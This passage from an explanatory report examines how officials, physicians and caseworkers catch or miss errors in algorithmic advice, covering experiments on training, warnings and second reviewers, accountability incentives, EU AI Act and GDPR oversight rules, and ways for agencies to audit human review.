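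For the last fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair. Those who had practised with faults the aid missed did no better than the others. They had learned to watch the gauges when the aid gave no alarm, but not to check its diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues describe a 2006 experiment with the opposite pattern. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system more closely when there was no alarm. Similarly, an official who has practised on mistyped salaries may get better at comparing figures but still never check whether an exception is missing.

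Most of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had not checked every reading they needed. But a fifth had checked everything and still ordered the wrong repair. Telling these students to check more would not have helped, because they had trouble interpreting what they saw.

The practice probably raised sensitivity to missed faults. Students who had experienced failures looked up more information while the system seemed fine (19 requests a minute, compared with 14), so they had more evidence to judge by. However, the researchers did not count how often students rejected a correct diagnosis, so we can't tell whether some of the improvement came from general suspicion.

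Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that a system's failures affected people more than its correct advice did, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour. Practice with failures is therefore powerful but easy to overdo. If half of the practice cases contain an error, officials may conclude that half of all advice is wrong.

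Reviewers trained on a concentrated set of errors could override too much correct advice. If the hypothetical Reviewer A used a threshold suited to advice that is wrong half the time, A would make 200 false overrides and 778 correct decisions in 1,000 cases with only 100 errors. With the best threshold, A would make 913 correct decisions. An agency that trains people this way should therefore tell them how rare errors are and end the training with a batch that has the usual share of errors.

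### Feedback and instruction in the field

A report on an official's overrides leaves out the errors that the official accepted. Reviewer A rejected 150 of 1,000 recommendations, and 60 of those 150 were wrong and 90 were right. Feedback on the rejections would encourage A to object less often, and would not reveal any of the 40 errors that A let through. To find such errors, the office also has to recheck some of the 850 recommendations that A accepted. A random sample of 100 would contain about five errors.

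People do not always learn from seeing results. In *Education Increases Decision-rule Use*, Neumann, Hengeveld and colleagues (2022) asked 171 people to predict the first-year grades of 20 applicants to a Dutch psychology programme, and of another 20 a month later. For each applicant, participants received a prediction from a formula based on school grades and an admission test, and they saw the applicant's real grade after making their own prediction. The researchers found no sign that people became more accurate or used the formula more as a session went on.

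The formula explained only a quarter of the variation in grades, so even a sensible prediction was often wrong, and people could learn little from a single result about whether they had been wise to depart from the formula. The physicians who saw whether each fictitious patient recovered had a similar difficulty. An official who learns on appeal that the contract gave a salary of €3,450 gets much clearer feedback and may learn more from it, though none of these experiments tested that.

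About half of Neumann and colleagues' participants also watched a ten-minute video explaining why formulas usually predict better than people do and why adjusting a formula's predictions tends to make them worse. Immediately afterwards, they departed from the formula less than the other participants did (by 0.72 standard deviations) and predicted more accurately (by 0.53). A month later, they still followed the formula more closely (by 0.44), but the difference in accuracy had shrunk to 0.14, which could easily be chance.

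People who had watched the video followed the formula about as closely after a month as before, while the others had moved closer to it, for reasons the researchers could not establish. The video is limited as training in checking advice because it taught people to accept advice in general. That was right for a formula that predicted better than they did on average, and in every group people's own predictions still tracked the real grades less closely than the formula's did. But someone whose software goes wrong for one recognisable group, such as students with part-year jobs, has to learn when to depart from it.

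Training in the field itself has the most promising results, though they do not come from a randomised comparison. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 written descriptions of breast images, each with an AI's estimate of cancer risk. Ten residents were in their first three years, and the other ten were more advanced and had completed a breast imaging rotation. The table shows how often they chose the right next step, such as a biopsy, with minimum sensitivities calculated as for the mammogram experiment.

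| | AI estimate right | AI estimate wrong | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% | at least 0.6 |
| Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% | at least 2.6 |

The advanced residents accepted more of the right estimates and rejected more of the wrong ones than the early-stage residents did, so they were not just more sceptical. When residents rated their confidence in the AI's estimate from 1 to 5, the advanced residents typically gave right estimates a 5 and wrong ones a 1, while the early-stage residents typically gave right estimates a 4 and wrong ones a 3.

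The rotation may explain only part of the advanced residents' advantage, since they also had more years of general practice. The task also favored people with knowledge, because the wrong estimates were off by 33 to 80 percentage points and contradicted findings that the residents could read on the same page. The early-stage residents put only 44% of the malignant cases in the right category even when the AI's estimate was right, so wrong advice does not explain all of their errors.

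### Warnings and confidence cues

A warning takes seconds to read, so an agency would much prefer it to a 20-hour course. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings with an invented medical task. People looked at pictures of tissue and decided whether there were more dark or light cells, which indicated whether the patient had a fictitious disease. Each picture came with an AI's label, which was wrong on 10 of the 60 pictures, always those with the same narrow majority of one colour.

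In the first experiment, with 175 students, some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest got no figure. In the second, with 198 people online, half read a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. The table uses the published averages from the period when people had the AI's help. For correct advice, it includes only pictures as hard as those the AI got wrong.

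| | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No figure | 71% | 5% | 2.2 |
| "80% correct" | 80% | 6% | 2.4 |
| "20% wrong" | 87% | 7% | 2.6 |
| No warning | 71% | 6% | 2.1 |
| General warning | 83% | 6% | 2.5 |

People who were warned caught more errors but rejected hardly any more of the correct advice, so the warnings seem to have helped them tell wrong advice from right, not only made them more suspicious. Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the AI's errors works better than stressing its accuracy, but the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant. There is stronger evidence that a warning works better than no warning, at least for the "20% wrong" message and the general one.

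The warnings may have worked by keeping people looking at the cells. They did not work by revealing that the AI could fail, because participants in the first experiment who were not given an error rate later estimated it at 22%, fairly close to the true 17%, and still followed much of the AI's wrong advice. These participants also followed it more as the task went on, while those who had read "20% wrong" stayed equally cautious throughout.

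Participants only needed to look, because they had all shown in practice that they could do the task. A warning does not give people new abilities, so it would not help an official recognise the error if they had never heard of the graduate threshold. If that official rejected the refusal just to be safe, they would be acting on suspicion rather than recognising the error.

The general warning also had some effect after the AI was removed. In the second experiment, people who had read the warning then misjudged about 14% of the pictures that the AI used to get wrong, while those who hadn't read it misjudged about 28%. But in a third experiment, people with both the AI and the warning still made more errors than a group that never had the AI. The experiments took about 15 minutes, so they can't show how a warning affects officials who have seen it every day for a year.

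Older research was less encouraging. According to Neumann and colleagues, most attempts to remove bias by warning people about it have failed, though asking people to consider the opposite of their own prediction helps moderately. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded in 2010 that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The new results do not contradict this, because the warnings reduced the bias but did not remove it.

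A cue that changes from case to case can give people more information than a general warning. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a cue with 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The physicians diagnosed six cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating shown as a red, amber or green light. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families.

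Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% CI: 1.4 to 13.9). If the cues made no difference on the three cases with correct advice, they raised scores on the other three by about 15 points. But the published summary does not report the two kinds of case separately, so the cues may also have made physicians doubt some correct advice, or trust it more.

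The reminder and the light should work differently. A reminder that is the same for every case can change how much people trust the advice overall, but it can't help them tell which recommendation is wrong. The light can do that if it turns red more often for wrong advice, acting as a second opinion from other software. The trial tested the two together, so it cannot show which one helped. All the participants also had at least ten hours of AI training, according to the trial's registry entry, *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*. The trial therefore shows that the reminder and light together can help people who already have training, but not whether a light would work as well without it.

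An agency that copies the idea should test how often all the models make the same mistake. If they have all learned the same wrong reading of a statute, the light will be green when the official most needs a warning.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Agencies can also require officials to record their own decision before the software shows its recommendation. This makes them read the file, so it should help most with those who would otherwise accept a recommendation to refuse without reading further.

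In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested making people decide before they saw the advice, making them wait for it, and showing it only if they pressed a button. These "cognitive forcing" measures reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Staff who dislike a step may do it carelessly, for example by entering "refuse" every time just to see the recommendation.

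Recording a first judgement does not stop people from abandoning it. Students in Hayden and colleagues' study ranked their diagnoses before consulting the chatbot, and 26 of them still ended up less accurate. People can also hold on to a first judgement too firmly, as many participants in the hotel-review experiment did when the AI was right. Lower overreliance alone is therefore weak evidence that people can tell right advice from wrong.

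Whether people see the AI's advice before or after forming their own judgement may also matter less than one would expect. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which some clinicians used AI as a first opinion and others as a second opinion. Both groups diagnosed better than clinicians with conventional resources.

The extra time is easier to predict. If an official needs six minutes to decide a case alone and three to decide it with advice, requiring a decision before seeing the advice adds at least three minutes per case, or 50 hours for 1,000 cases. An agency could require this for a random fifth of cases, which would add about ten hours. It could also require it only when the software recommends a refusal, but officials could then infer the recommendation from being asked to decide first.

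Recording the official's first judgement also shows where the official and the software disagree. Reviewer A, who judged 70% of cases correctly alone, would disagree with the software in 340 of 1,000 cases. Those 340 include 70 of the software's 100 errors, so another person could concentrate on those cases. The other 30 errors, where A made the same mistake as the software, would go unnoticed among the 660 cases where the two agree.

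### Second reviewers

What a second reviewer adds depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose two people both perform like Reviewer A, who rejects 60% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice, and make their mistakes independently. For 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, the possible rules give:

| Rule | Errors caught | False overrides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 60 | 90 | 870 |
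| Reject the advice if either objects | 84 | 171 | 813 |
| Reject the advice only if both object | 36 | 9 | 927 |
| A third person decides disagreements | 79 | 25 | 954 |

If one objection is enough, the office catches more errors mainly because it rejects more advice overall. If both reviewers must object, it makes more correct decisions but misses almost two-thirds of the errors. Only the last rule, under which a third person decides disputed cases, improves on a single reviewer in every column. This result assumes that the third person decides 90% of those cases correctly, perhaps because there are only 210 of them and there is time to read each file.

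Real reviewers may not be this independent. The 2010 review found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. Two officials who both see "refuse" before opening the file may skip reading it for the same reason, and two who trained together may both be unaware of the graduate threshold. A second reviewer might see the first one's decision and, half the time, agree without checking. If that reviewer otherwise checks as well as Reviewer A, the pair catches 72 errors instead of 84 when either can object.

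The agency can reduce this overlap by hiding both the recommendation and the first decision from the second reviewer. It could also choose a reviewer with different knowledge, such as a lawyer to check a caseworker's files. A second signature is not protection in itself, because someone can sign without opening the file.

### A trial that would settle the effect of training

To learn whether training works, an agency would have to train some randomly chosen officials and not others. The rest could take an unrelated course of the same length, so that a day away from casework or a sense of being watched would affect both groups equally. Officials talk to each other, so assigning whole offices would be safer than assigning individuals, although it requires more people. With enough offices, further groups could take an AI-literacy course, practise with the software's real failures, or do both.

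Everyone should then decide cases with right and wrong advice as part of their ordinary work. The researchers would plant the errors in test files that look like real ones, so that no applicant is refused by mistake. About 5% of the advice might be wrong, or the share might match the error rate the agency finds in its own software. If half the advice were wrong, officials would do better simply by being suspicious of it, and they would soon become more watchful.

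A trial with a realistic error rate needs many participants. Suppose untrained officials catch half of the errors on average, training adds ten percentage points, and individual officials' true detection rates have a standard deviation of 20 points. If each official decides 100 test cases, five of them with wrong advice, the trial would need about 130 officials in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if it assigned whole offices rather than individuals. With 22 people in each group and three errors per person, as in the 2025 trial of physicians, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 28 points or more.

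The main result should be sensitivity, published with the shares of wrong and right advice that each group rejected. Otherwise the training could look successful only because it made officials more likely to reject advice, whether right or wrong, as the stern talk did with Reviewer A.

The researchers should repeat the test unannounced after three to six months, and include some kinds of error that the training did not cover. Students in the spacecraft study learned to watch for missed faults but still followed a wrong diagnosis, and officials who have learned to spot one kind of error may be just as unprepared for another kind.

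## Who answers for a wrong decision

Suppose an official has had all the training on offer and still refuses a permit because a clerk typed a salary of €2,450 instead of €3,450. The applicant appeals and encloses her contract. The appeal body can easily correct the decision but will find it harder to say who should answer for it, because the clerk, the official, a manager and a software supplier all contributed to it.

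People often confuse transparency, traceability and accountability when discussing such cases. A decision is transparent if people can see the reasons for it. It is traceable if someone can later reconstruct how it was made, including the data, the software version and the people involved. A person is accountable for a decision if they must explain and justify it to someone who can question it and impose consequences.

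An agency can have one of these without the others. If it publishes its salary rule but doesn't store the salary the software used for each applicant, the rule is transparent but its decisions can't be traced. A full log of a complicated model's calculations makes a decision traceable even if nobody can explain the model's weights. Anyone could follow the averaging rule behind Robodebt, yet the government kept using it for years after critics pointed out the mistake.

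### One refusal on appeal

If business rules produced the advice, the appeal body can compare the salary in the rule trace with the contract and see within a minute that the refusal was wrong and which figure caused it. The trace doesn't show who typed the figure or whether the official compared it with the contract.

If a learned model produced the advice, its log might contain the time, the model version, the input data and the result, "refuse, 87%". The agency can rerun that version with the correct salary. With the invented weights used earlier for this applicant, the advice changes to "grant", so the typing error caused the advice to refuse.

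The appeal body could also ask for a run of the model without the +0.9 for nationality. With the mistyped salary, the probability would then be 73%, which still leads to a refusal, so nationality did not decide this case. It would decide the case of someone with the correct salary but a contract too short to earn the −0.5, who would score 60% with nationality counted and 38% without it. An appeal body that looks only at the case file will not learn this. The agency can't do any of these runs if it has overwritten the old version of the model.

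The third record is the official's own note. A note such as "Salary below threshold, advice followed" only repeats the recommendation. A note that has to name a document and page is more useful. If it reads "contract, page 2: €2,450" and that page gives a different figure, the official either misread the page or never opened it, and the appeal body can ask which.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
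|---|---|---|
| Rule trace | Which rule and salary the software used | Whether the official checked the salary |
| Model log | What the software advised, and what it would have advised with the right salary | Whether the weights are lawful |
| Official's note | The reason the official gave | Whether the official formed it before seeing the advice |

If the error is a missing exception for recent graduates, more of the responsibility falls on the people who wrote and approved the rules. The trace shows that they left the exception out and that every similar applicant has the same grounds for complaint. The official may still be at fault for not knowing the law.

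### Does being held to account make people check?

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), students flew simulated flights with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Those who had to account for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than those who did not.

Professional pilots did not respond in the same way. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference, perhaps because pilots already feel so responsible that an experimenter can add little. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, a 1996 abstract on parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots, reports that people who saw themselves as accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. This is weaker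 evidence, because conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more.

In a smaller experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more identification errors, except among students who were accountable for their performance. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because there were only about 13 students for each combination of reliability and accountability. In a thesis on the subject, Wilkins considers it unclear whether the older findings on accountability apply to today's systems.

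Whom people answer to also matters. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla suggest in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that managers may expect the people they report to will value an algorithm's advice for its objectivity. A manager who expects this has a reason to follow the algorithm whether or not its advice is right.

### Caseworkers and the fear of blame

The best evidence from a real office comes from *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026). The employment service of the Swiss canton of Fribourg introduced an algorithm that predicted how long each new job seeker would stay unemployed, so that caseworkers could spot people at risk of long unemployment and help them early.

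The experiment covered 3,183 job seekers and 86 caseworkers between October 2013 and February 2014. After a first meeting, the caseworker estimated how long the person would need to find work. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the caseworker then saw the algorithm's prediction.

The canton had wanted to help people with long predicted unemployment, but caseworkers did the opposite. When the prediction was 90 days or less, caseworkers who saw it were more likely to hold a second meeting within a month. These job seekers also found work sooner, with no sign of lower earnings afterwards. People with long predicted unemployment gained little. Sanctions, places on training programmes and the number of applications caseworkers demanded hardly changed.

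Arni and Körtner explain this by blame. If someone with poor prospects stays unemployed for a year, a supervisor can put it down to a difficult case. If the algorithm predicted 60 days, the caseworker has no such excuse. In the simplest version of their model, supervisors expect a case to end within a time *κp*, where *p* is the predicted duration and *κ* sets how strict they are. If the caseworker expects the case to last *b* days without extra effort, the smallest effort that avoids blame is

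*e* = 1 − *κp*/*b*

where *e* is the share of the duration that the effort removes. Suppose *κ* is 1 and the caseworker expects 100 days. A prediction of 80 days then calls for enough effort to shorten the case by 20%, and one of 60 days for enough to shorten it by 40%. A prediction of 100 days or more calls for no extra effort.

A second version of the model adds luck, so effort improves the odds of meeting the target but doesn't guarantee it. Effort then makes the most difference when the target is demanding but within reach. This fits the finding that caseworkers added the most meetings where they too had expected a short spell.

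In the half without predictions, caseworkers did not hold more early meetings with people they expected to find work quickly, which counts against the simpler explanation that they generally prefer easy cases. But nobody measured fear of blame, and the model assumes that supervisors looked at the predictions. Seeing a prediction of quick success might also have encouraged caseworkers to pursue it, even if they weren't thinking about a supervisor. The blame explanation is plausible because supervisors did watch results. In a Swiss survey cited in the paper, 23% of caseworkers had written performance targets, and another 57% had no formal targets but discussed their results with supervisors.

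The algorithm also predicted very poorly. It explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, while the caseworkers' own estimates explained 3.3%. The canton used these almost worthless predictions to direct effort, and this changed who got attention.

The experiment suggests that people who answer for results direct their effort to the cases where they are most likely to be blamed, which may not be the cases where the software is wrong. It did not measure whether caseworkers caught wrong predictions. When software recommends a decision, following it may be the safest way to avoid blame. Arni and Körtner cite work by Albright (2023) on American bail decisions, where judges followed algorithmic recommendations because this protected them from blame if a defendant reoffended.

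A short calculation shows how strong this pull can be. Let *P* be the chance, in the official's own view, that the advice is wrong. Suppose an official who follows wrong advice gets blame *B*, and one who rejects right advice gets blame *C*. Rejecting the advice then brings less expected blame only if

*P* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

If following wrong advice and overriding right advice bring equal blame, the official should reject advice that is more likely wrong than right. If overriding right advice brings three times as much blame, the official should follow the advice until at least 75% sure that it is wrong. If following wrong advice brings three times as much blame, 25% is enough. Changing the blame therefore changes how sure the official must be before rejecting advice, but it does not by itself help the official tell right advice from wrong.

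Accountability can raise sensitivity only if it makes people look at more evidence. Asking officials how they checked a case is more likely to do this than asking why they disagreed with the software. The Home Office reportedly takes the second approach with the tool that Privacy International complained about, requiring officials to give reasons only when they reject its recommendations.

### What the AI Act requires

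In the European Union, most of the rules on human oversight of AI are in the AI Act of 2024, as amended in July 2026. The Act divides duties between a provider, which develops a system and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name, and a deployer, which uses it. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a public authority can be either. An immigration service that builds and uses its own model is both.

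The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include tools that help authorities examine asylum, visa and residence permit applications. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Awareness is a modest demand, since Skitka's students knew that their aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

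Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. An appeal can easily take more than six months, so an agency that deletes its logs at that point may destroy evidence that the appeal body needs.

Article 4, on AI literacy, covers AI systems of every risk level. It used to require organisations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Commission proposed dropping this duty, but Parliament and the member states kept a softer version, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). Steptoe's *EU AI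 Act Amendments Enter Into Force* adds that the law no longer requires any specific level. An agency could probably comply by holding a course, even if the course doesn't change how many errors its staff catch. The separate requirement that high-risk systems have competent overseers remains.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a person harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system the right to ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. People can also complain to a national supervisory authority under Article 85, as Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* notes. The right to an explanation does not cover AI medical devices, as van Kolfschooten (2024) notes in *A health-conformant reading*, so a patient whose radiologist followed a wrong AI rating can't use it.

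Much of this is not yet in force. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 in areas such as migration, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed the dates, cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision as reasons.

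The delay covers Articles 14 and 26. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to systems classified as high-risk, and the classification rules are also postponed. An applicant who tries to use it before December 2027 may well fail. According to Legal 500, systems already in use on the relevant date come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must eventually comply regardless. The Act as passed in 2024 gave those systems until August 2030.

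Some of the software that officials use may fall outside the Act. The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A plain set of business rules would probably be exempt, however many people it affects. Robodebt, for example, averaged annual income, which requires no such inference.

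### Automated decisions and data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, covers automated processing of personal data by any method, so it has no such gap. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions, for example where a law authorises such decisions and provides safeguards.

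A human signature may not be enough to take an agency's decision outside Article 22. In December 2023, the European Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A lender had refused someone a loan, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The case concerned two separate companies, so it is less certain that the ruling applies within a single agency. But if an official signs whatever the software recommends, an applicant has a good argument that the decision was automated.

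To judge whether officials draw strongly on the software's advice, it would be better to look at cases where the agency knows the advice is wrong. If officials follow nearly all of that advice, they are drawing on it strongly by any reasonable meaning of the word. A high rate of agreement across all cases would not be enough, because an official who checks everything will also nearly always agree with good software.

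The Court of Justice ruled on the right to an explanation in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on her data, and that a complex formula would not meet this requirement. It suggested that telling a person how much different data would have changed the result might be enough. If a company claims that its method is a trade secret, an authority or court must see the material and weigh the competing interests.

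For the permit, such an explanation could read: "If the recorded salary had been €3,000 or more instead of €2,450, the advice would have been to grant the permit." The applicant would see the typing error at once, so more errors of this kind may be caught if applicants see the explanation than if only officials do.

The Dutch data protection authority says in its guidance on meaningful human intervention that the reviewer must have a real influence on the outcome, not just a symbolic role. That depends on the reviewer's knowledge and authority, and on the time, information and screen design that the organisation provides. This approach is closer to the experimental evidence than requiring awareness alone, because the organisation has to create the conditions for checking.

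### Green's criticism

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies and found that they rely on a kind of oversight that, on the evidence, people mostly can't provide. Green argues that these policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and suppliers pass responsibility to whoever signs the decision.

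Experiments since then support Green on many tasks, but not all. Factory workers with a reference picture and a heatmap, and radiology residents with training in breast imaging, rejected the great majority of wrong advice. Some people can therefore catch wrong advice, but an agency can't assume that the people overseeing its algorithm can. Green's proposal allows for this by requiring an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public could then examine and approve the plan.

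His point about blame is even stronger when the software is good. When errors are rare enough, an imperfect reviewer makes the most correct decisions by almost never objecting. An agency that judges staff by their accuracy and then disciplines them for missing an error punishes them for behavior it rewarded. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* had already warned in 2006 that accountability could erode if computer systems weaken their users' sense of responsibility.

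Human review also has benefits that do not depend on catching errors. An official can consider facts that the software has no field for, such as that an applicant missed a deadline because she was in hospital. If the official is named, the applicant knows whom to write to, and if the official gives reasons, an appeal body can test them. These are good reasons to keep a person involved, provided that the official has enough discretion and time.

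Agencies usually defend their software by saying that a person checks every decision. An agency that says this should have to show how many errors that person finds. Human review can also be defended as a chance for applicants to be heard, but an official who listens well may still miss most wrong recommendations, so an agency that gives this reason needs some other protection against wrong advice.

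### Dividing the duties

Much of what decides whether an official catches an error happens before the file arrives. The people responsible for those conditions should answer for them:

| Who | What they should answer for | What they should be able to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Those who choose the software | Its error rate on the agency's own cases | Test results, and old versions of the rules or model |
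| Those who train staff | Whether staff recognise its known failures | Detection and false override rates after training |
| Those who set caseloads | Whether there is time to check | Measured checking times beside the daily quota |
| The official who decides | Checking the facts that decide the case | A note naming the documents |

Managers' duty to set a workable caseload is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a careful check takes 12 minutes and a manager expects 60 decisions in an eight-hour day. The official can check at most 40 cases, so the manager has in effect decided that at least 20 will go unchecked. If one of those decisions turns out to be wrong, the official's note will probably look careless, but the quota is the more likely cause of the error.

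An inquiry into a wrong decision should therefore ask for the quota and the test results as well as the note. An official is still responsible if they had time to open the contract and didn't, or if they wrote that they had checked a document when they hadn't.

### Records that would show whether review works

An override rate is weak evidence by itself, but it limits the share of errors officials could be catching. If 3% of the advice is wrong and officials reject 1% of all advice, they can't be catching more than a third of the errors, even if every rejection is justified.

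To get closer, the agency has to re-examine samples of both accepted and rejected advice. Reviewers should not see the recommendation or the first decision. Suppose officials accepted 9,900 of 10,000 recommendations and rejected 100. Reviewers check all 100 rejections and find that 60 were right. They also check 300 of the accepted recommendations and find six errors, or 2%, which suggests about 198 errors among all 9,900. Officials therefore caught 60 of about 258 errors, or 23%, and wrongly rejected about 0.4% of the right advice. Their sensitivity would be about 1.9, so they can tell right from wrong advice fairly well, but they object very rarely.

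Six errors are too few for a precise estimate. The true error rate among the accepted recommendations could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 4.3%, so the detection rate could be between about 12% and 45%. The agency needs a larger sample or a more direct test.

Seeded test cases measure more directly how often officials catch errors. The agency puts files with known errors into the ordinary queue and withdraws them before any letter goes out. With 200 such files, a detection rate of 25% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, or somewhat more because some officials catch more errors than others. The files should include every kind of failure the agency knows about.

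These results are far more informative about an office and its software than about individual officials, so agencies should be careful about using them to judge individuals. An official who catches 60% of errors in the long run has a 32% chance of catching two or fewer of five errors planted as a test. A manager who treated that as failure would often punish people for bad luck, and colleagues would learn to reject anything that looks like a test.

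Appeals can't replace these checks. Only people the agency refuses have a reason to appeal, so a permit granted on a forged diploma will not appear in appeal statistics. Many of the people refused never appeal either.

Finally, an outside body, such as a court, regulator or parliamentary committee, has to see the figures and be able to act on them. If an agency has promised that its staff catch errors, but the seeded cases show that they miss three in four, that body should be able to stop the software from recommending refusals until the agency fixes the problem.
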